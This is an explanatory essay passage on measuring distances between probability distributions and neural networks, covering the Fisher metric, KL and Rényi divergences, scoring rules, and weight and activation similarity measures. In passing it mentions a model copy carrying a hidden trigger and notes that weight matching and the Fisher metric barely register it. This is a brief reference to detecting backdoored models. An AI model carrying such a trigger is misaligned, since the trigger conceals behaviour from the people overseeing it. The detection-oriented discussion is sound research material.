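In 1972 the Soviet mathematician Nikolai Chentsov proved that, up to scale, only one rule for measuring the length of a step is unaffected by irrelevant detail. Suppose that each time we flip a coin, we also flip an unrelated fair coin. There are now four possible outcomes instead of two, but the second coin's result gives no information about the first coin's bias. The first coin's result is a *sufficient statistic*, a summary that keeps everything relevant to telling the candidate distributions apart.

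Straight-line distance fails this requirement. If the first coin's probability of heads moves from 0.50 to 0.51, the squared distance is 0.01² + 0.01² = 0.0002. If we record both coins, four probabilities each move by 0.005, and the squared distance is only 0.0001. The *Fisher metric* divides each square by the probability at which the step starts:

$$ds^2=\sum_i \frac{\delta_i^2}{p_i}$$

This gives 0.0004 in both cases.

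Nagaoka (2023), in *The Fisher metric as a metric on the cotangent bundle*, gives the exact statement. Suppose that for every $n\ge2$, a rule assigns a number to each pair of small steps from the same distribution $p$ on $n$ outcomes, and that this number is linear in each step and varies continuously with $p$. If splitting outcomes in fixed proportions never changes the number, the rule is a constant times the Fisher metric, with the same constant for every $n$. The theorem doesn't assume that lengths are positive or that the order of the two steps is irrelevant. Its requirement is also weaker than the data-processing inequality. If neither splitting outcomes nor merging them back can lengthen a step, splitting must leave the step's length unchanged.

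The proof begins at the uniform distribution. All $n$ outcomes are interchangeable there, so relabelling them can't change the squared length of a step $(\delta_1,\dots,\delta_n)$, which must therefore be a constant times $\sum\delta_i^2$. Splitting every outcome into the same number of equal parts turns one uniform distribution into a larger one, which links the constants for different $n$. The proof then moves to distributions with rational probabilities, each of which is a uniform distribution with some outcomes merged. For example, halving the second outcome of (⅓, ⅔) gives (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), and a step of $(\delta,-\delta)$ becomes $(\delta,-\delta/2,-\delta/2)$. Its squared length at the uniform distribution is $3(\delta^2+\delta^2/4+\delta^2/4)=4.5\,\delta^2$, so it must also be $4.5\,\delta^2$ at (⅓, ⅔), which matches the Fisher formula. Continuity extends the result to irrational probabilities.

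Nagaoka uses these steps, which resemble Chentsov's, to prove a companion theorem about variance and covariance instead of the Fisher metric. The squared Fisher length of a step is its chi-squared divergence, so the Fisher length, as we saw, limits how many standard deviations the average of any score can move. A natural measure should limit something people care about, and this bound shows that the Fisher metric does.

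Chentsov's original theorem covers only finite sets of outcomes. Later versions allow continuous ones, but they require the metric to work on an enormous space of distributions. *Chentsov's theorem for exponential families* (Dowty, 2017) points out that a particular statistical model might have some other natural metric that doesn't extend to the larger space. Dowty rules this out for exponential families, a class that includes the bell curves, if the metric meets two requirements. Taking $n$ independent samples must multiply squared lengths by $n$, and replacing the samples with their standard summary must leave lengths unchanged. The proof relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many samples approximately follow a bell curve whatever the family.

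If we start from the data-processing inequality instead, we need an extra assumption for continuous outcomes. In *The Uniqueness of the Fisher Metric as Information Metric*, Lê (2016) proves that the Fisher metric is unique under a strong continuity condition, and conjectures that without this condition other metrics would also satisfy the inequality.

### From small steps to long distances

To find the shortest path between two distributions, replace each $p_i$ with $u_i=2\sqrt{p_i}$. A small change $\delta_i$ in $p_i$ changes $u_i$ by $\delta_i/\sqrt{p_i}$, so the Fisher length of a step is just its straight-line length in the new coordinates. Since the probabilities add up to 1, the squares of the $u_i$ add up to 4, and every distribution lies on a sphere of radius 2. (Nielsen (2018), in *An elementary introduction to information geometry*, also describes this geometry as spherical.) The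 shortest path is an arc of a great circle, with length

$$d_F(P,Q)=2\arccos\sum_i\sqrt{p_i q_i}$$

This *Fisher distance* runs from 0 for identical distributions to $\pi$ for distributions with no overlap. Hellinger distance is the straight-line distance between the corresponding points on a sphere of half the radius, so for nearby distributions the Fisher distance is about twice the Hellinger distance.

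Changing a coin's probability of heads from 0.50 to 0.51 moves it a Fisher distance of about 0.020. Changing it from 0.001 to 0.011 moves it about 0.147, over seven times as far, although total variation is 0.01 both times. The second distance is larger because the change takes fewer flips to detect. The Fisher distance times the square root of the number of flips is roughly the number of standard errors between the two coins, so a gap of two standard errors takes about 10,000 flips for the first pair and about 185 for the second. The normal approximation behind this rule is poor when heads are so rare, but the answer is reasonable. In 185 flips, a coin with probability 0.001 shows no heads 83% of the time, compared with 13% for a coin with probability 0.011.

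The distance also depends on which paths are allowed. Consider bell curves with a fixed standard deviation $\sigma$. If every intermediate distribution has to be another such curve, the Fisher distance between two of them is the gap between their means divided by $\sigma$, so curves whose means are ten standard deviations apart are at distance 10. If the path can pass through any distribution, the distance between the same two curves is less than $\pi$. Chentsov's theorem fixes the length of each step, but someone still has to choose which distributions the path may pass through.

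KL divergence agrees with the Fisher metric for small steps. To see this, write $q_i=p_i+\delta_i$ and use $\ln(1+x)\approx x-x^2/2$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\sum_i(p_i+\delta_i)\ln\!\left(1+\frac{\delta_i}{p_i}\right)\approx\sum_i\delta_i+\sum_i\frac{\delta_i^2}{p_i}-\frac12\sum_i\frac{\delta_i^2}{p_i}=\frac12\sum_i\frac{\delta_i^2}{p_i}$$

The first sum vanishes because the changes add up to zero. *Entropy, Divergence, and Majorization in Classical and Quantum Thermodynamics* (Sagawa, 2020) gives the same expansion, with an error that shrinks like the cube of the change. So for small changes, KL divergence in either direction is approximately half the squared Fisher distance. For the coin that moves from 0.50 to 0.51, KL divergence and half the squared Fisher distance are both about 0.0002.

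This doesn't single out KL, because all smooth f-divergences agree at short range apart from scale, as Nielsen also explains. They disagree only over longer distances. Between the coins at 0.001 and 0.011, half the squared Fisher distance is 0.0108, while KL is 0.0164 or 0.0077 depending on the direction. To choose between measures at that range, we need a further requirement.

### Evidence that adds up

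One candidate is additivity over independent parts. Xiaosheng Mu, Luciano Pomatto, Philipp Strack and Omer Tamuz proved the theorem about additive divergences that the discussion of Rényi divergence has already mentioned, in *From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Rényi Divergences and Back Again*. Suppose a divergence is additive, obeys the data-processing inequality, and is finite whenever the ratios between the two distributions' probabilities have an upper and a lower limit. Then it has the form

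$$D(P,Q)=\int D_\alpha(P\|Q)\,dm_1(\alpha)+\int D_\alpha(Q\|P)\,dm_2(\alpha)$$

where the orders $\alpha$ run from ½ to infinity, and $m_1$ and $m_2$ are non-negative weights on them.

The proof compares pairs of distributions. Suppose one pair has larger Rényi divergences than another at every order and in both directions. The four economists show that, for large enough $n$, some processing step turns $n$ samples from the first pair into $n$ samples from the second. By the data-processing inequality, $D$ is then at least as large for the first set of samples as for the second. Because $D$ is additive, dividing by $n$ gives the same inequality for the original pairs. So $D$ can depend only on the Rényi divergences, and it must rise with them. Additivity then makes the dependence linear, which gives the integral.

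The theorem rules out many measures but leaves open the weights on the Rényi divergences, and these can determine which of two distributions counts as nearer to a reference. In the earlier example of two updates to an assistant, $Q_1$ moved 10 points of probability from good answers to poor ones, and $Q_2$ raised the probability of catastrophes from 0.001 to 0.011. Putting all the weight on order 1 makes $Q_2$ nearer to the reference $P$, while putting it all on order 2 makes $Q_1$ nearer. Both choices satisfy every condition of the theorem. If all the Rényi divergences had ranked the two updates the same way, every additive measure that obeys the data-processing inequality would have given that ranking too.

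### Learning in stages

Additivity over independent parts doesn't cover an observation whose second stage depends on the first. Baez and Fritz (2014), in *A Bayesian Characterization of Relative Entropy*, require a measure to handle those too, and this leads them to KL divergence. (*Relative entropy* is another name for it.)

They consider a measurement that produces a reading from each state of a system, and a hypothesis about how likely each state is given each reading. Combining the hypothesis with the actual distribution of readings gives a prior distribution over the states. Baez and Fritz want a number for how much someone would learn by replacing this prior with the true distribution, and they impose four requirements:

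- When one measurement follows another, the numbers for the two stages add up to the number for the whole process.
- The number is zero when the hypothesis gives the true distribution.
- If a coin with probability $\lambda$ of heads decides which of two measurements to carry out, the number is $\lambda$ times the first measurement's plus $1-\lambda$ times the second's.
- When a sequence of cases approaches a limit, the number at the limit may be suddenly lower, but not suddenly higher.

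They prove that only constant multiples of $\mathrm{KL}(\text{truth}\|\text{prior})$ qualify. The last requirement is weaker than ordinary continuity, which KL divergence doesn't satisfy because it can be infinite at every point of a sequence and zero at the limit.

For example, learning how often answers are catastrophic contributes 0.0164 of the 0.0165 nats in $\mathrm{KL}(Q_2\|P)$, and learning how the remaining answers divide into good and poor contributes the other 0.0001.

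A simple case shows where the logarithm comes from. Suppose one state is certain to be the true one, and let $g(a)$ be the measured difference when its prior probability is $a$. Now suppose the prior gives probability $a$ to the correct group of states and, within that group, probability $b$ to the correct state, so that state's overall prior probability is $ab$. The differences from the two stages must add up to the total, so $g(ab)=g(a)+g(b)$. The only reasonably continuous functions that turn products into sums are multiples of the logarithm. The full proof, which repairs a flaw in an earlier argument by the mathematician Dénes Petz, extends this result to cases where the true state is uncertain.

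The requirements are attractive for measuring expected learning. But the third one assumes that we want an average over what actually happens, which also fixes the direction of the divergence. Someone who cares about the worst case has little reason to accept it. The maximum log ratio, for example, adds up over independent parts but fails the coin-flip requirement, because it equals the larger ratio however unlikely the coin is to choose that measurement.

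### Scoring a forecaster

Another approach is to ask what a mistaken belief costs. Suppose a forecaster reports a distribution $Q$ and receives a penalty $S(Q,i)$ if outcome $i$ occurs. If the true distribution is $P$, the expected extra penalty for reporting $Q$ instead of $P$ is

$$d(P,Q)=\sum_i p_i\,S(Q,i)-\sum_i p_i\,S(P,i)$$

A scoring rule is *proper* if this is never negative, so that honest forecasters can't expect to do better by misreporting their beliefs.

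For any proper rule, $d$ is a Bregman divergence, or a close relative that can be zero for different distributions. Let $F(P)=-\sum_i p_i S(P,i)$, which is minus the lowest expected penalty achievable when $P$ is the truth. For a fixed report $Q$, the graph of $-\sum_i p_i S(Q,i)$ as a function of $P$ is a plane. Because the rule is proper, this plane touches the graph of $F$ at $P=Q$ and never rises above it. So $F$ is convex, and the plane is its tangent at $Q$. The gap between the two at $P$ is the extra penalty $d$, and this gap is how we defined a Bregman divergence.

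Two scoring rules are especially common. The *logarithmic score* is $-\ln q_i$, where $i$ is the outcome that occurred, and its extra penalty is $\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)$. The *Brier score* is the sum of the squared differences between the reported probabilities and the actual result, with the outcome that occurred counted as 1 and the others as 0. Its extra penalty is the squared Euclidean distance $\sum_i(p_i-q_i)^2$. If one person reports 0.50 when the true probability is 0.51, and another reports 0.001 when the true probability is 0.011, the extra penalty under the Brier score is 0.0002 for both. Under the logarithmic score, it is 0.0002 for the first and 0.0164 for the second.

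Every Bregman divergence satisfies properness, so properness alone doesn't settle which of these two to use. But we can combine it with the requirement behind Chentsov's theorem. Jiao and colleagues prove that, with three or more outcomes, KL divergence is, up to scale, the only Bregman divergence that irrelevant detail doesn't change. They also prove the related result mentioned earlier, that no other Bregman divergence is an f-divergence. When the functions are smooth, a short argument for that result compares the divergences between $p$ and a nearby $p+\delta$. The f-divergence is approximately a constant times $\sum\delta_i^2/p_i$, while the Bregman divergence is approximately a quadratic in $\delta$ whose coefficients come from the second derivatives of $F$. If the two agree, these second derivatives must be proportional to $1/p_i$, so $F$ is a multiple of $\sum p_i\ln p_i$ plus terms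 that don't affect the divergence, and that function generates KL divergence.

With only two outcomes, KL is still the only Bregman divergence that is also an f-divergence, but other Bregman divergences also satisfy the data-processing inequality. Squared distance is one, because processing a coin flip never widens the gap between two probabilities of heads. With three or more outcomes, merging some of them can increase the squared distance, as we saw earlier. Jiao and colleagues found that earlier published proofs had overlooked the two-outcome case. A uniqueness theorem about beliefs in general therefore might not apply to a single yes-or-no question.

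The same split appears in a theorem Fischer published in 1972, which Jiao and colleagues restate. If the penalty depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred, and there are three or more outcomes, then the logarithmic score is the only proper rule, up to scale and an added constant. For a smooth penalty $f$, properness requires $p_i f'(p_i)$ to be the same for every outcome, since otherwise the forecaster could lower the expected penalty by shifting a little probability from one outcome to another. With three or more outcomes, we can hold $p_1$ fixed while varying $p_2$, so $x f'(x)$ must be constant and $f$ must be a logarithm. With two outcomes, $p_2$ is always $1-p_1$, so $x f'(x)$ only has to take the same value at $x$ and $1-x$. Many functions meet this condition, including the one for the Brier score.

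All these results also depend on the probabilities adding up to 1. Lê notes that when the total can vary, many metrics other than Fisher's satisfy Chentsov's requirement. Shun-ichi Amari, a founder of information geometry, found in 2009 that without a fixed total, KL is only one of a family of divergences that are both Bregman divergences and f-divergences.

### The dispute over the right score

Some philosophers hold that the aim of belief is accuracy, and they have argued about scoring rules because they need a way to measure it. James Joyce, in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism* (1998), used this idea to argue that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability. Suppose someone is 60% confident that it will rain and 60% confident that it won't. Their Brier penalty is 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 whether or not it rains. Someone who is 50% confident of each gets a penalty of 0.50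 either way, so the first person is certain to be less accurate than the second.

Patrick Maher objected in 2002 that this depends on how we measure distance from the truth. If we use absolute differences instead of squares, both people get a penalty of exactly 1, and no other pair of beliefs is better than the first person's in both kinds of weather. Joyce's conditions exclude absolute differences, but Maher argued that Joyce hadn't justified those conditions. Properness also excludes absolute differences. In 2009 Joel Predd and colleagues proved that Joyce's conclusion holds for every continuous, strictly proper score that adds up over the propositions in question, so the argument works with either the Brier or the logarithmic score.

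Other purposes require choosing one measure. The argument for the Brier score usually relies on symmetry, the idea that reporting $Q$ when the truth is $P$ should be as bad as reporting $P$ when the truth is $Q$. A symmetric Bregman divergence must come from a quadratic $F$, and if it treats all outcomes alike, it must be squared Euclidean distance. The economist Reinhard Selten gave a theorem of this kind in 1998, and Richard Pettigrew also uses symmetry to reach the Brier score in *Accuracy and the Laws of Credence* (2016). Selten also objected that the logarithmic score is too sensitive to tiny probabilities. A forecaster who assigns probability zero to an outcome that happens receives an infinite penalty, however good their other forecasts were.

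In 2012 Benjamin Levinstein replied to an earlier paper in which Pettigrew and Hannes Leitgeb defended the Brier score, objecting to how people would revise their beliefs if they used it. Suppose someone gives three hypotheses probabilities of 0.69, 0.01 and 0.30, and an unclear observation raises the total for the first two from 0.70 to 0.90 without favouring either. Minimising the expected Brier penalty adds 0.10 to each of the first two and gives 0.79, 0.11 and 0.10, so the far-fetched second hypothesis becomes 11 times as likely for no reason. The logarithmic score keeps their ratio the same and gives them about 0.887 and 0.013. Levinstein concluded that we should reject the Brier score as a measure of inaccuracy.

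Don Fallis and Peter Lewis raised another problem for the Brier score in 2016. Suppose the first of three hypotheses is true, and someone assigns the three hypotheses probabilities of 1/7, 3/7 and 3/7. They then learn that the third is false, and correctly update to 1/4, 3/4 and 0. They have ruled out a falsehood and become more confident of the truth, yet their Brier penalty rises from 1.10 to 1.125. Their logarithmic penalty falls from 1.95 to 1.39. It seems odd to call someone less accurate for learning something true and responding to it correctly, though a defender of the Brier score could reply that putting 3/4 on a single falsehood is a serious error.

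These objections weaken the case for the Brier score more than the infinite penalty weakens the case for the logarithmic score, at least as measures of how well someone learns from evidence. But a bounded score is easier to defend for a forecasting competition, where one careless forecast of zero probability shouldn't outweigh a year of good predictions.

### Why the theorems disagree

The theorems' requirements conflict, so no single measure can satisfy them all. The table shows one measure of each kind, with its values for the two updates to the assistant.

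| Measure | What leads to it | What it gives up | $Q_1$ from $P$ | $Q_2$ from $P$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher distance | Irrelevant detail never changes a step, and the shortest path gives the distance | Additivity | 0.210 | 0.148 |
| KL | Stages of learning add up on average | Symmetry, triangle inequality | 0.0226 | 0.0165 |
| Rényi, order 2 | Additivity and the data-processing inequality, with all the weight on order 2 | Adding up over dependent stages | 0.047 | 0.096 |
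| Squared Euclidean | Properness, symmetry and equal treatment of outcomes | Data-processing inequality, triangle inequality | 0.0200 | 0.0002 |

KL has the strongest claim as a measure of evidence or learning, because several independent arguments lead to it. But a developer who wants to know how dangerous an update is has a different purpose, and none of these measures was designed for it. Like the f-divergences, all four ignore the stakes and how similar the outcomes are to one another.

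Properness alone still allows a score to depend on the stakes. Suppose releasing an update gains 1 unit but has probability $p$ of causing a catastrophe that loses 100. Releasing is worth $1-100p$ on average, so it is worthwhile only if $p$ is below 1%. We can score a belief about $p$ by the result of acting on it. This rule is proper because nobody can expect to make better decisions by acting on probabilities they don't hold. A developer who believes 0.1% when the truth is 0.9% loses nothing, since releasing was right anyway. One who believes 0.9% when the truth is 1.1% releases the update and loses 0.1 units on average. Yet KL divergence from belief to truth is more than 50 times as large for the first developer.

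## Comparing networks by their weights and internal representations

The measures so far compare probability distributions, which for language models means comparing outputs. Anyone with copies of the networks can also compare their weights or activations, but must first decide which differences to ignore.

### One function, many sets of weights

Take a network with one input $x$ and two hidden units, each of which outputs zero unless its weighted input is positive:

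$$f(x)=a_1\max(0,w_1x)+a_2\max(0,w_2x)$$

With weights $(w_1,w_2,a_1,a_2)=(1,-2,3,1)$, the output is $3x$ for positive inputs and $2|x|$ for negative ones. Swapping the two units gives $(-2,1,1,3)$, which computes the same function but is a straight-line distance of $\sqrt{26}$, about 5.1, from the original weights. A network with all its weights at zero, which outputs 0 for every input, is closer to the original, at a distance of about 3.9.

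Rescaling causes the same problem. If we multiply $w_1$ by 10 and divide $a_1$ by 10, the function stays the same and the weights move by 9.4. A factor of 1,000 would move them by about 999, so the distance between two sets of weights that compute the same function has no upper limit. Renumbering alone gives a layer of 512 units more than $10^{1000}$ equivalent orderings.

One fix is to match the units first, by searching for the renumbering of one network's units that brings it closest to the other. With a single hidden layer, this is a standard assignment problem that computers solve quickly. In deeper networks, the best pairing in one layer depends on the pairing in the next, so practical methods improve one layer at a time and can miss the best overall match. Rescaling must be handled separately, usually by canonicalisation, which replaces all equivalent objects with the same standard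 one. We can rescale each unit until its incoming and outgoing weights are equally large, so that 1 and 3 both become $\sqrt3$. After both steps, all three versions of the two-unit network are at distance zero from one another.

Some redundancy remains after matching, since a unit with an outgoing weight of zero can have any incoming weights without affecting the output. Matching also doesn't separate models that have similar weights but behave differently. Model B, the copy with a hidden trigger, was already close to A and stays close after matching.

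A second repair is to check the loss $L$ (the average error on some data) along the straight path between two sets of weights. The *barrier* is how far the loss rises above what the endpoints would suggest:

$$\max_{0\le t\le 1}\Big[L\big((1-t)\theta_A+t\,\theta_B\big)-(1-t)L(\theta_A)-t\,L(\theta_B)\Big]$$

The weights halfway between the two-unit network and its renumbered copy are $(-\tfrac12,-\tfrac12,2,2)$. A network with these weights is correct for negative inputs but outputs 0 for every positive input. Matching the two networks' units before interpolating removes this barrier.

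*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that real networks with the same architecture tend to reach the same low-loss region, even from different random starts, once their units are renumbered. Part of that evidence comes from Samuel Ainsworth and colleagues (2022), who nearly eliminated the loss barrier between wide image classifiers but had less success with narrow ones. This helps explain why averaging the weights of two separately trained networks can preserve some of the abilities of each.

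The barrier is a poor distance, though, because two networks that make different mistakes at the same rate can have a barrier of zero.

The third repair measures a change in the weights by how much it affects the output. The Fisher metric gives a length to any small change in the output distribution, and so to any small change $\delta$ in the weights. The squared length is $\delta^\top F\delta$, where the Fisher information matrix $F$ is the average, over inputs and outputs, of the outer product of the log-probability's gradient with itself. As before, half the squared length approximates the KL divergence between the original and changed output distributions, averaged over inputs.

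Suppose the two-unit network predicts a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 centred on $f(x)$. For positive inputs, the output depends only on the product of $w_1$ and $a_1$. Adding 0.01 to $w_1$ and subtracting 0.03 from $a_1$ barely changes this product, and the Fisher length of this step is zero. Adding 0.03 to $w_1$ and 0.01 to $a_1$ moves the weights just as far but raises the output at $x=2$ from 6 to 6.2, which gives a KL divergence of 0.02 nats between the old and new predictions.

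The full matrix is far too large for modern models. With 8 billion weights it would have $6.4\times10^{19}$ entries, so researchers often keep only the diagonal, which treats each weight separately. In the example, however, the diagonal gives the harmless step about a fifth of the squared length of the harmful one, when it should give zero. Even the full matrix describes only small changes, and like $D_{\text{avg}}$ it gives a rare trigger prompt very little weight.

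### Comparing activations

Comparing activations avoids some of these problems, and the networks can have different architectures and the layers different widths. Researchers give both networks the same $n$ inputs and record one layer's activations from each in matrices $X$ and $Y$, with one row per input and each column's mean subtracted. They then have to decide which transformations of a layer's activations should not count as differences.

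*Canonical correlation analysis* (CCA) finds the weighted sum of the columns of $X$ and the weighted sum of the columns of $Y$ that correlate most strongly, then repeats this with sums uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The average of the correlations $\rho_1,\rho_2,\dots$ is a similarity score between 0 and 1. The score doesn't change under any invertible linear transformation of $X$ or $Y$, even one that stretches a direction a millionfold.

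*Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) first computes, within each network, the similarity of every pair of inputs. It then compares the two tables of similarities. In its linear form,

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\langle XX^\top,\,YY^\top\rangle}{\|XX^\top\|\,\|YY^\top\|}$$

where the top line multiplies the tables entry by entry and adds up the products. CKA ignores rotations, reflections and a change of overall scale, but it doesn't ignore stretching in one direction.

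*Procrustes distance* rotates or reflects one cloud of activations to fit the other as closely as possible and measures what remains:

$$d(X,Y)=\min_{Q}\|X-YQ\|$$

Here $Q$ ranges over rotations and reflections. Researchers usually scale both matrices to length 1 first, so the distance runs from 0 to $\sqrt2$.

Procrustes distance belongs to a family of *shape metrics*, which Alex Williams and colleagues described in 2021. Each metric is the minimum distance between two representations over a chosen group of length-preserving transformations. Allowing only renumberings of neurons gives a strict comparison, and allowing all rotations gives Procrustes distance. The triangle inequality always holds, because if one transformation fits $Y$ to $X$ and another fits $Z$ to $Y$, applying both to $Z$ leaves it no further from $X$ than the sum of the two distances. This argument requires the transformations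 to preserve lengths, so scale again has to be standardised beforehand.

*Neighbour overlap* (mutual $k$-nearest neighbours) finds the $k$ inputs whose representations are closest to that of a given input in each network, computes the fraction of these $k$ neighbours that the two networks share, and averages this fraction over inputs. It uses distances only to choose the neighbours.

| Measure | What it ignores | Version that obeys the triangle inequality |
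|---|---|---|
| Mean canonical correlation | any invertible linear map | $\sqrt{1-\text{mean}}$, for equal widths |
| Linear CKA | rotation, reflection, overall scale | $\arccos(\mathrm{CKA})$, but not $1-\mathrm{CKA}$ |
| Procrustes | rotation, reflection, and scale if standardised | the distance itself |
| Neighbour overlap | anything that preserves the lists of neighbours | $1-\text{overlap}$ |

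The versions in the last column are pseudometrics on activations, and metrics once we treat representations at distance zero as one.

Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated directions of equal variance, and a second network stretches one of them tenfold. The mean canonical correlation is 1, a perfect match, but CKA is 0.71 and the Procrustes distance is 0.67, almost half its maximum. The next layer could undo the stretch by adjusting its weights, which is a reason to ignore it, as CCA does. But the relative size of activations affects how a network learns and which directions matter most. Simon Kornblith and colleagues gave this as part of their reason for proposing CKA in 2019.

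### How reliable the scores are

A score of 0.71 also means little unless we know what unrelated representations would score. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger, Wen and Brbić generated pairs of unrelated random matrices, using 128 to 4,096 inputs and 128 to 2,048 neurons. Scores for CKA, CCA and Procrustes rose with the ratio of neurons to inputs. For Gaussian noise with $n$ inputs and $d$ neurons on each side, CKA is about $d/(n+d)$, which is 0.5 when there are as many neurons as inputs and 0.89 when there are eight times as many. Real activations concentrate in fewer directions, so their chance scores are lower. CCA is worse still, because once both layers have at least as many neurons as there are inputs, every canonical correlation is 1 for almost any pair of representations.

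Neighbour overlap is much steadier. Its expected value by chance is $k/(n-1)$ whatever the width, or about 0.01 for 10 neighbours among 1,024 inputs.

Depth also inflates scores, because researchers commonly compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Comparing two 30-layer networks this way gives 900 chances of a high score. Gröger and colleagues confirmed with random "networks" of 2 to 128 layers that the maximum CKA rises with depth even when the two networks have nothing in common.

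Their correction shuffles the inputs of one network, which destroys any true correspondence, and then recomputes the whole analysis, including the search over layers. It repeats this 200 times. If $\tau$ is the 95th percentile of the resulting scores, a raw score $s$ becomes $(s-\tau)/(1-\tau)$, or zero if it falls below $\tau$. With a threshold of 0.5, a raw CKA of 0.6 becomes 0.2. In the random tests, the corrected score wrongly reported similarity no more than about 5% of the time, as intended.

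Shuffling can't show what causes a real similarity. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a CKA of 0.864 between untrained language models and 0.612 between trained ones, and concludes that learning makes representations more different. The result shows at least that a shared architecture can produce high CKA between networks that haven't learned anything.

### Similar outputs with different representations

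*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that a small KL divergence between two models' output distributions doesn't guarantee that their representations are similar.

Their theorem covers models that turn each input into a vector $f(x)$, the embedding, give each label or token a vector $g(y)$, and set

$$p(y\mid x)\propto e^{f(x)\cdot g(y)}$$

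Most language models and image classifiers compute their probabilities by applying a softmax to the dot products of an input embedding $f(x)$ with the output embeddings $g(y)$. Applying an invertible linear map to every $f(x)$ and the compensating map to every $g(y)$ leaves these probabilities unchanged. Earlier work proved a converse. If two such models give exactly equal probabilities, and their vectors don't all lie in a smaller subspace, then their embeddings differ only by an invertible linear map, which CCA ignores.

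Two models can have nearly equal output distributions and still have different internal representations. In one construction, the first model gives every label vector the same length $\rho$ and places each input's embedding nearest in angle to the vector of its correct label. The second model shuffles the label vectors and moves the embeddings along with them. As $\rho$ grows, both models become nearly certain of the same answers, so the KL divergence between them tends to zero. The embeddings don't depend on $\rho$, so the difference between the two models' embeddings stays the same.

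A small example shows why this works. In the first model, the labels cat, dog, ship and truck are at the top, right, bottom and left of a circle, and every image's embedding is at its label's position. The second model swaps dog and ship. No linear map can turn one arrangement into the other, because linear maps keep opposite points opposite, and cat is opposite ship in the first model but opposite dog in the second. When the embeddings lie on a circle of radius 1, the KL divergence between the models is 0.13 nats at $\rho=3$ and 0.0005 nats at $\rho=10$, while the mean canonical correlation is 0.5 in both cases.

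At $\rho=10$, the first model assigns a cat photo a 22,000 times higher probability of showing a dog than a ship, and the second reverses that ratio. The reversal barely affects the KL divergence because both probabilities are below 0.0001. But the embeddings depend on the logarithms of such ratios, however small the probabilities are.

Nielsen and colleagues also simulated their construction. Raising $\rho$ from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean canonical correlation never exceeded 0.001.

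A corollary is that if every input in a dataset has a single correct label, two models can both come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible loss and still have embeddings that no linear map connects. Near-perfect performance therefore doesn't determine what a network computes internally, and a tool built to read one model's activations may not work on another model that behaves similarly.

The team looked for the same effect in trained networks by repeatedly training a classifier with two-dimensional embeddings on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photos in ten classes. In one run, the cluster of trucks lay between automobiles and ships, and in another it lay between automobiles and horses. The two runs had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18 but a mean canonical correlation of only 0.55, which shows that models with nearly equal losses can arrange their classes differently. The result doesn't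 demonstrate the theorem, because the KL divergence between the two runs was about 1.1 nats, which isn't small. Two dimensions is also an extreme restriction, as language models use thousands.

A stricter distance between distributions does guarantee similar representations. The *log-likelihood variance distance* compares log-probabilities directly. For each label $y$, its main term is

$$\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_x\!\left[\frac{\ln p(y\mid x)}{\psi_y}-\frac{\ln p'(y\mid x)}{\psi'_y}\right]}$$

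where $\psi_y$ is the standard deviation, across inputs, of the log ratio between the probability of $y$ and that of a fixed reference label. The distance takes the largest such value over the labels, with a similar term for inputs and two smaller ones that make it a metric. Unlike KL divergence, it gives an improbable label as much weight as a probable one. In the simulation it stayed at about 1.32 while KL divergence vanished.

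If this distance is at most $\varepsilon$ and the embeddings have $M$ dimensions, the theorem shows that the dissimilarity between representations, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most $2M\varepsilon$. This bound is useful only when $\varepsilon$ is below $1/(2M)$, or 0.0005 for a model with 1,000 dimensions. The two CIFAR-10 runs were 1.55 apart, so the bound gave no information about them. The proof also requires the probabilities of all labels but one, which is demanding with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

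Representations may still tend to be similar in practice. The team trained up to 20 copies of each of several small networks, with layers 16 to 256 units wide, on artificial data. Wider networks were closer together on the new distance and had more similar representations, so something about larger networks or their training seems to produce a similarity that a small KL divergence alone doesn't guarantee.

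### Whether models converge on one representation

Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Among 78 vision models, those that solved more tasks had neighbour lists more similar to one another's. The team also compared vision models with language models by giving the vision models images from Wikipedia and the language models their captions. Better language models had neighbour lists closer to those of the vision models.

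Huh and colleagues also argued that image and text models trained with certain methods would reach the same table of similarities if images and text were both lossless records of the same events. These methods would give two records a similarity equal to the logarithm of how much more often they occur together than chance predicts, and that number would be the same for images and text. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that the argument fails when records lose information, and real captions leave out most of what a picture contains.

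The highest overlap between vision and language was about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether this was strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement with much left to explain. The result also depended on the measure. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) point out in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* that Huh and colleagues found only a "very weak trend" with CKA.

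Gröger and colleagues applied their correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models from the same setting. The correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after correction. The correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39 when they used Procrustes distance, and stayed near 0.85 when they used neighbour overlap. They concluded that models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on how far apart the inputs are. They named this view Aristotelian and described it as refining Huh's hypothesis rather than refuting it.

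Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, questioned whether those neighbours were really close. Ten neighbours among 1,024 items are the nearest 1%, and in a collection that small, the nearest neighbour of a car photo may be a different kind of vehicle. When the team enlarged the collection to 15 million items, overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 in large collections. When the team instead compared the nearest 1% of the collection at every size, the agreement between vision and language models held steady, as did the trend for better language models to agree more with vision models.

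This suggests that image and text models share broad categories and differ over details. Longer captions improved agreement only up to 100–250 words, so missing information doesn't explain the whole gap. Koepke and colleagues also tested newer language models, whose agreement with vision models had levelled off instead of rising with ability on reasoning and knowledge benchmarks. *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026) likewise finds that the ten directions of greatest variation capture most of the alignment between modalities, though capturing neighbour overlap takes about 100.

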